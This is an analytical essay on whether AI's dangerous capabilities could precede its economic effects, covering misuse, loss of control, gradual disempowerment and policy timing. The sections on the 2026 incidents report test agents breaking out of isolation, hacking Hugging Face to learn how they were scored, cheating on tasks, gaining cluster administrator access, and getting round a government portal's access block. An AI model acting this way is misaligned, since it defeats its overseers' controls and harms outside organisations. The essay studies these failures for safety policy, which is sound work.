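Adoption surveys and profit figures track how AI is spreading through ordinary firms, but they may be a poor guide to its most serious dangers, some of which require only one company or group of people to use it. Kokotajlo argued this years before *AI 2027*, in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). He thought it was a mistake to conclude, as he sometimes heard people do, that transformative AI must be at least five years away because AI was not yet having massive economic effects.

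Kokotajlo proposed that forecasters instead predict when the "point of no return" will come, after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. It could come well before any visible disaster, for example when a company deploys a system without realising that it has dangerous aims. He expected a drawn-out period rather than a single day.

### Two dates and two lags

The argument starts from the premise that growth will speed up only some time after AI gains the abilities needed to speed it up. A point of no return would also follow from new AI abilities after some delay. But the abilities may be different, and so may the delays, so there is no particular reason to expect the two events to come together. If C is the year in which the abilities arrive and L is the delay that follows, the danger comes before the growth when

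C(danger) + L(danger) < C(growth) + L(growth)

Suppose AI that could bring about a point of no return arrives in 2035 and does so by 2037. Ada expects AI to transform the economy in 2049, twelve years after that point, so growth figures would give her no warning. Cleo expects the transformation in 2034, so she would have three years' warning. People who accept the diffusion view's long lag therefore have more reason than others to distrust growth as a warning sign, unless dangerous abilities also depend on wide use, as Narayanan and Kapoor think the most advanced abilities do.

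The premise about growth seems fairly safe. Kokotajlo thought it unlikely that space mining, fusion power or 3D printing would speed up the world economy within about twenty years. However, growth can also lead to better AI, because customers' money pays for chips. If dangerous AI needs far more computing power than investors will fund in advance, some economic effects may have to come first. But AI companies have multiplied their revenue since 2024 without visibly changing national growth, so they may be able to advance AI considerably before growth statistics change.

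Price is one reason dangerous abilities could arrive before AI transforms the economy. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to do many jobs more cheaply than people. A system that costs a million dollars a day to run couldn't replace accountants, but a political faction might pay that much for a brilliant strategist. In another of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a human-level AGI costs $10,000 per hour of thought, which is too expensive to transform the economy, but it is clever enough to neutralise its opponents. These scenarios illustrate how the danger could come first, but they don't show that a single brilliant strategist would win.

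The delays could differ because new products need factories and have to compete with established firms, while a war or political campaign can be over quickly. Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico. Kokotajlo accepts that many wars take longer, but he thinks an AI with dangerous aims might not need a war. It might only have to persuade the people in charge that its safety training had worked and that anyone who disagreed was paranoid. In 2020 he described the opposition to such a system as a tiny group of researchers and "weirdos" who wrote blog posts. This part of the argument is weaker now because there would be many more people to persuade. By September 2026, for example, Australia's prime minister was complaining to OpenAI's chief executive about the behaviour of its agents.

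Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, yet world growth took off only around 1850. A reader of *Against GDP as a metric* on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that growth was already speeding up by 1700, since world population was growing by 0.18% a year, twice its earlier rate. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the leading countries would be a better measure than world output, but thought that most of his argument still held. It probably does, because hardly anyone alive in 1700 could have noticed so small a change. But the conquests took about two centuries, during which Europeans had to build fleets and ports. The precedent suggests that conquerors can gain from a technology before everyone else adopts it, but it doesn't show that they can do so within a few years.

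Growth could even fall as the danger rises. In a comment on *Against GDP as a metric*, Barnett pointed out that economies may slow down at first while firms pay to adopt a new technology, as in the J-curve. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano thought AI products would take much less time to develop than earlier products, so companies could deploy each generation widely before a substantially better one existed, which implies a short lag between AI's capabilities and their economic effects.

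Kokotajlo makes a good case that ordinary growth is weak evidence of safety. He is less convincing when he argues that the point of no return will probably come before growth accelerates, a view he still held when he looked back on the essay. He lists many ways this could happen, but one could also list many ways growth could accelerate first, and neither list would show which is more likely.

### What each danger needs

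Dangers that could come early include misuse, loss of control inside an AI company, and rapid progress that a laboratory keeps secret. Loss of control here means AI systems pursue aims their developer didn't intend, and the developer can't stop them.

| Danger | Who has to use the AI | What access it takes | What else has to happen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | One person or group | A capable model without effective safeguards, and any materials or equipment that AI can't supply | Nobody stops the attack |
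| Loss of control | One developer | Computing power, a way to reach other systems, and freedom to act without approval | Monitoring fails, and the AI keeps running after people try to stop it |
| Secret progress | One laboratory | Enough chips, and money to pay for them without selling the best model | AI speeds up research a great deal, and outsiders don't find out |

None of these cases requires hospitals or accounting firms to change how they work, so slow diffusion offers little protection. But capability alone doesn't cause harm. A model that could break into a bank can't do so from a computer with no connection to anything else. Harm also depends on access and permissions, meaning who can use the model, what it can reach and what it may do without asking. A developer can change these in an afternoon, without any change in the model or the economy.

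### Novices in a biology laboratory

Narayanan and Kapoor exempt misuse from their argument that AI's effects will be slow. Attackers don't need a committee's approval, but they face some of the same obstacles to adopting AI as a hospital does. They have to learn what the model is good for, notice when it is wrong, and carry out steps that it can only describe.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps with such work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on tasks that together resembled part of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind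 and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

Four participants with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three central tasks, which was the main measure. The difference was not significant. The models often recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. This is good evidence that models can do very well on biology tests without giving beginners much practical help.

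The result is weaker evidence that AI gave no help at all. The team had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people succeeded that the study had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI did get further at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. An analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

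The trial can't show how much later models would help. GPT-5 became available to participants only in the last two weeks or so, and far more capable models have come out since. Biology tools built on such models have also improved, and people have had more practice with AI. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial also doesn't cover trained biologists, who are better at spotting a wrong answer. But the team supplied a working laboratory and simplified some of the tasks, so a real attacker would face obstacles that the participants didn't.

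### Agents that got out of a test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It intended to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another, but they bypassed both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

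The agents seem to have carried out the attack mainly to find out how the test was scored, and it did not raise their scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Most agents had already found the required answer by cheating, but mistakenly believed that the scorer would also check how they had found it.

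METR's account has limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and those agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential information, although METR reports that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where it notes otherwise.

The breach shows that AI can cause a serious incident without spreading far through the economy. The model mainly responsible was for internal research, and OpenAI never intended to release it. About a fifth of American firms used AI at the time, but that seems to have mattered only because customers helped pay for the computing power. The agents did depend on older technologies that were already widespread, since they attacked another company over the internet.

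OpenAI later found that running a model with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the model's tendency to break into computer systems by a factor of more than 100. This is OpenAI's own figure for one kind of test, and it reflects changes in instructions as well as in permissions. Still, it suggests that how a developer runs a model can greatly affect how dangerous it is. But permissions can't fully contain a capable system, because the agents in July gained access that nobody had given them. Developers can rely less on a model's initial restrictions as models become more capable.

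The incident was also far from a permanent loss of control. Some agents identified the attack as wrong and refused to join in. Many stopped when their runs ended, and OpenAI began shutting down the remaining tests on 19 July. The agents would have needed computers that OpenAI couldn't switch off to escape its control permanently. They had made some progress towards that, gaining administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters before the company stepped in.

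The agents in July had been given a hacking task, but in an earlier, less serious case in Australia, the agent was doing ordinary research. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was looking up public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. A statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some information, and the agent found a way round the block. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

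### Progress that outsiders can't see

Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have understood the Medicare breach for nearly three months. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*, OpenAI discovered it in August and told the government on 10 September by writing to a public mailbox. Australia's systems had also failed to detect it, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that investigators would look into why. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays in Canberra as well.

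If a company can take this long to disclose a break-in, it could presumably keep quiet about a fast-improving model. Kokotajlo imagined a cold war in which the superpowers kept most of the world's best AI research off the market, so growth stayed normal even though the technology to raise it existed. He also imagined research moving so fast that much better systems appeared before the first had any effect on growth. If a laboratory built a better system every six months, and each took three years to affect the growth figures, it would have built six successors by the time the first one did.

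This requires AI to speed up research far more than it has so far. METR estimated that AI had roughly doubled the speed of research at Anthropic. The laboratory would also have to pay for its chips without selling its best model, while a rival that sold all its models would have more revenue to spend. The laboratory could raise money by selling older models, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, or a government could pay. Staff and suppliers would also have to keep quiet.

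The incidents of 2026 are evidence that such secrecy is possible for a few months, but not that any company has made a secret leap. OpenAI describes the internal model behind the July attack as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also in the test. A real leap would do harm only if somebody misused the new system or its developer lost control of it. Secrecy would make misuse or loss of control more dangerous because outsiders would have less time to prepare.

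### What better security could have stopped

Defenders of the diffusion view can reply that poor security contributed as much to these incidents as the AI's abilities did. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't understand the significance of these findings. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of many of its models for misbehaviour, but not in the tests in question. The Australian portal was an outdated system, and the responsible minister has asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected site.

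The agents also had trouble turning ability into results. They duplicated and sometimes blocked each other's work, as people in a badly run company might. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched never joined the message board. Even a large group of capable agents with plenty of computing time does not necessarily have power.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the claim is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch the next one. The agents also exploited previously unknown flaws, and ordinary precautions are less likely to stop attacks of that kind.

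In response to the July breach, which OpenAI called a "warning shot", the company delayed some of its largest training runs and now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools. Kokotajlo had suggested judging the speed of AI's takeoff partly by whether small failures come early enough for people to learn from them, and by this standard the breach was useful.

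But OpenAI can fix only its own systems. Everyone else has to update theirs, and the diffusion view gives good reasons to expect this to be slow. An attacker who needs only one outdated government portal could have many to choose from for decades.

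## Risks that grow as AI spreads, and the case for spreading it

Some dangers don't depend on AI being widely used. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face when most American firms weren't using AI. Other dangers grow only as ministries, hospitals and accounting firms hand their work to AI, so they emerge while AI's effects are spreading through the economy or once they reach all of it. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes the most far-reaching of these dangers. It argues that people could permanently lose control of their societies even if no AI system ever rebelled.

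### When institutions stop needing people

Governments and companies serve people partly because laws and elections make them, and partly because they need people's work. A state funded by taxes on wages loses money when workers strike or emigrate. An employer has to treat its staff well enough to keep them. If AI did the work and taxes on AI companies funded the state, governments and companies would lose much less by ignoring people.

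In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) summarises how Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen in several areas at once. In the economy, people lose their jobs and their part in business decisions. In culture, AI produces more and more of what people read and watch, and may exploit their weaknesses. In politics, AI runs an efficient bureaucracy in which citizens have no real say. Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. For example, a government that can shape opinion with AI can make it harder for unemployed citizens to organise.

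Making every AI system obey its owner wouldn't prevent this. A company whose directors insist on making every large decision themselves may lose customers to a rival that leaves such decisions to AI, until the directors do the same. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, made a similar argument about competition in an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people could keep formal authority after losing real influence, and might even be prosperous. A minister, for example, might sign every decision but have nobody left on the staff who could draft a different one.

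Jedlička objects that these scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. Real societies also push back, and he expects serious conflict as AI spreads. *How to Count AIs* (2026) lists steps voters could take, such as keeping AI out of critical sectors or making developers vary their training methods so that their systems don't all develop the same goals. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, raises the possibility that people could deal with gradual problems as they appear, whereas they may not see an AI takeover or a coup coming until it is too late.

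These are good reasons to doubt that the slide is inevitable, but they assume that people will still have influence when they decide to use it. A longer lag makes that more likely. If AI takes thirty years to spread through accounting, a strike by accountants in the tenth year still stops most audits, and the country has had several elections to change the rules. If it takes three years, the accountants may have no work left to withhold by the time they organise. But when change is slow, people may get used to each small loss. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whose related scenario Jedlička also criticises, uses the image of a frog in slowly heating water.

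The Alignment Forum post also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, since well-aligned AI might be less selfish and more competent than people. That could be true of many decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* offers a useful test, counting disempowerment as permanent only if there is no realistic way to restore people's influence. By that test, a country could sensibly let AI set its bus timetables, or even its interest rates, if it could later take back control.

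### Jobs, incomes and shared suppliers

How many people lose their jobs to AI depends heavily on how fast it spreads. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from widespread use of AI to people who can't find paid work and then can't afford necessities. Suppose AI halves the number of accountants a country needs. If accountants work for 40 years and their ages are evenly spread, half will retire within 20 years, so firms could make the whole reduction over that period without dismissing anyone. If the change takes five years, only an eighth will have retired, and another three-eighths will lose their jobs. The slower path still harms young people, because hardly anyone new can become an accountant for 20 years. Young people may already be losing out in this way in some American occupations.

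The main objection is that mass job loss may never happen, since people who lost tasks to earlier machines moved to new ones. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed think that if AI progress is rapid, the share of American adults who work or look for work will fall fairly slowly, from 62% to 55% by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall to AI, which is around 10 million jobs, or about 400,000 a year. Amodei, by contrast, suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. The economists' forecast is reassuring about AI that leaves people plenty to do, but much less so about strong AGI, which might not.

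Incomes could become more concentrated even if the economy did very well. Suppose wages make up 60% of a country's income, and AI doubles that income but cuts wages' share to 20%. Total wages fall by a third, and the income of those who own AI and other capital rises by more than the country's total income does. In the rapid scenario, the economists expect the richest tenth of American households to hold 80% of all wealth by 2050, which Karger and colleagues liken to inequality before the Second World War. They also cite an argument that tax systems make this worse, because companies can deduct the cost of machines while governments tax labour.

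Wiblin objected to Duvenaud that if people own all the AI, its profits still go to people. That is true of people as a whole, but it doesn't help an accountant who owns no shares. The state could tax the profits and pay her an income, though she would then depend on a government that no longer needed her work. A longer lag gives people more time to save and governments more time to change their taxes, but it also gives the first firms to use AI well more years of high profits before their rivals catch up.

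Dependence on AI in critical systems is a different problem, and it is worse when many organisations use the same few suppliers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of language model use by companies' own software. A single fault could therefore affect many companies at once. Suppose ten power companies each rely on an AI system that fails one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, two or more companies will fail on the same day about once in 60 years. If all ten share one system, they will all fail together about once in three years, even though each company's failure rate is the same in both cases.

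A longer lag lets power companies discover such faults while they still have staff who can run the grid by hand. But if the lag is long and the companies don't train replacements, those staff may retire before the faults are found.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object that companies have good reason to keep people in control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth buying. They cite self-driving cars, where Waymo, which they regard as the most cautious of four large developers, stayed ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that social media turned out differently. People can easily blame a carmaker for a crash, but they can rarely prove that a video feed caused a social harm. A blackout, like a crash, is easier to blame on a company. The slow loss of skills that makes a blackout longer is harder to trace, so companies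 may do too little about it.

### Defences where people use AI

Narayanan and Kapoor take job losses, inequality and concentrated power very seriously. They doubt that these harms could end humanity, but they think that if AI is a normal technology, such harms matter far more than a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. They believe risk arises mainly at deployment, so they want most of the defences there.

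Their example is phishing, in which a criminal writes an email that tricks an employee into giving away a password. A model helping with a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a thief. Making the model refuse would mostly hurt honest users, because a criminal can break the job into harmless-looking pieces. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work regardless of who or what wrote the message.

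They call this approach resilience, meaning society's capacity to deal with harm and keep working. It includes protecting the free press, building technical expertise in government, making companies report accidents, and helping defenders adopt AI. They also want people to stay in control of consequential uses, with regulation to ensure this where markets don't. They expect organisations to trust a system with important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones, which would rule out a robot that stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch them quickly.

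This seems right about clumsy systems, but a system might behave well in minor jobs and then cause harm once it had more power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it. In Asterisk's joint essay, the *AI 2027* team agrees that outside controls help with weaker systems, but expects them to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. The Hugging Face breach also poses a problem for a policy that focuses on deployment, because the model mainly responsible never went on sale.

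The alternative is nonproliferation, or keeping powerful AI in a few hands. A government might restrict exports of chips, license developers, or ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor argued against relying on nonproliferation in May 2026, in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no equivalent, and they think open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Restrictions would have to become steadily harsher to keep working. They would also leave everyone relying on the same few models, so a single flaw could expose them all, as happened to Windows users when computer worms spread in the 2000s.

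A few months could still be valuable if defenders used them to repair their systems. Resilience also has a weakness, because it requires a great many organisations to act. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the American government is bad at organising this. In May 2026 they saw no concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency and auditing. They also concede that some resilience policies, including the open release of models, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue those policies cautiously and be ready to change course.

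### Spreading AI without becoming dependent on it

Narayanan sums up his advice to policymakers as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion." The *AI 2027* team broadly agrees about promoting diffusion. Both camps in the joint essay think it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy, because the products are useful, people learn what AI does well and badly, and defenders get tools to use against attackers. But they don't recommend "ramming AI into everything as fast as possible".

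The case for defenders is clearest in computer security. Google has added language models to software that searches open-source programs for flaws, and the software now finds some that older methods missed. Defenders can use such tools more effectively than attackers because they have deeper access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that automated tools have been finding flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Although anyone could download these tools, they came to be used mainly for defence.

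Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this history includes a bad period. In the early days of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They expect AI to cause real trouble for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, many of which can't afford good defences. Even when a tool is on the market, a school may have no one who can run it.

Wide use also creates dependence that is hard to reverse, though some uses create far more of it than others. A hospital that uses AI to look for security flaws in its network can stop and be no worse off than before. If it replaced its pharmacists with AI ten years ago, it can't go back within a week, and perhaps not within a decade if nobody has been training pharmacists. Searching for security flaws brings much of the defensive benefit of wide use with little of the dependence. A government can therefore encourage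 the use of AI in general and still be careful about what AI replaces.

This is consistent with the joint essay, in which both camps agree that no current system should have autonomous control over data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions. The *AI 2027* team thinks it may one day make sense to give AI systems important responsibilities, after rigorous proof that they are aligned or adequately controlled.

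### Is a long lag safer?

Workers, schools and tax offices would have far more time to adapt and to learn from early adopters' mistakes with Ada's 20-year lag than with Cleo's five-year lag. The risks of job loss and gradual disempowerment look lower in Ada's future, provided people see the change coming and act while employers and governments still need them.

Slow adoption could make attacks more dangerous. Suppose criminals learn to use a new model within six months, but a typical hospital takes ten years to install defences good enough to stop them. The hospital is exposed for nine and a half years. If it took two years, it would be exposed for only eighteen months. Slow adoption could also leave a few companies and governments with powerful systems for decades, while everyone else had little experience of them. This matters less if rivals can match the leader within months, as Narayanan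 and Kapoor expect, and much more if automated research lets one company get far ahead.

But the lag can differ between uses. A hospital could install AI defences in a few months and still take 20 years to change how its doctors work. It would be safest if defences spread quickly and AI replaced people slowly. Without intervention, the opposite may well happen, because a company that wants to cut its wage bill has a strong reason to adopt AI quickly, while a school that prevents an attack sees no visible return on its spending. Paying for defences in places like schools and hospitals would therefore probably improve safety more than trying to speed up or slow down AI adoption in general.

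### Which date each decision follows

Some safety measures have to be ready when the AI is, while others can wait until firms use it widely.

| Decision | Date it depends on | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Capability arrival | A thief can run a stolen copy straight away |
| Outside testing | Capability arrival | Testers may find dangerous abilities before anyone uses them |
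| Incident reporting | Capability arrival | Serious failures can happen before a product goes on sale |
| Oversight of internal deployment | Capability arrival | The developer is usually the first user |
| Retraining | Economy-wide impact | Workers need to know which jobs will remain |
| Social insurance | Economy-wide impact | Claims rise when people lose work |
| Taxes on capital or AI profits | Economy-wide impact | Revenue from wages falls as AI takes over paid work |

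Ada and Ben both expect AI to transform the economy in 2049, so they can agree on a timetable for retraining. But Ada wants model weights secured by 2029, while Ben sees no need to secure them until 2044. If a government isn't sure who is right, it should plan security around Ada's date, because nobody can recall a stolen model.

*Radical Optionality* argues that governments need years to build the institutions that could oversee transformative AI, so they have to start before the AI exists. Some policies that respond to economic impact also take years to prepare. If a new system of social insurance takes six years to design, pass and set up, Ada's government can start in 2043. Cleo expects the transformation in 2034, so her government would have to start in 2028, a year before AI can do most cognitive work.

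Most of the joint essay's policy recommendations concern the earlier date, when AI can do most cognitive work. Both camps regard alignment as unsolved and want more research on it, along with controls that would still work if alignment failed. They want independent auditors to test the most advanced systems during and after training, legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and more technical expertise in government. They also want governments to watch for an intelligence explosion that a company keeps secret, and the public to learn quickly about new capabilities and safety incidents. People whose forecasts for strong AGI are 40 years apart can agree on these measures because they would be useful even if strong AGI never came. Encouraging diffusion is the only recommendation that is mainly about the wider economy.

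The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey prefer policies that suit gradual change. Among them, 71.8% supported retraining for workers affected by AI, 37.4% supported a universal basic income, and 13.7% supported a job guarantee. The general public supported both targeted help and the broader programmes. Karger and colleagues note that slow, uneven diffusion may call for targeted help, while fast, broad automation may require changes to tax and redistribution on a scale unprecedented in peacetime.

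There is some evidence that targeted help works. According to one cited study, an American programme for workers who had lost jobs to foreign trade shortened unemployment by nearly four months on average and raised their total earnings by more than $18,000. But those workers had other jobs to go to. Retraining would do much less for people whose next job AI could also learn, and they would need another source of income. A government that doesn't know which situation it will face could pay for retraining now and pass a law that automatically starts a wider benefit if employment falls below a set level.
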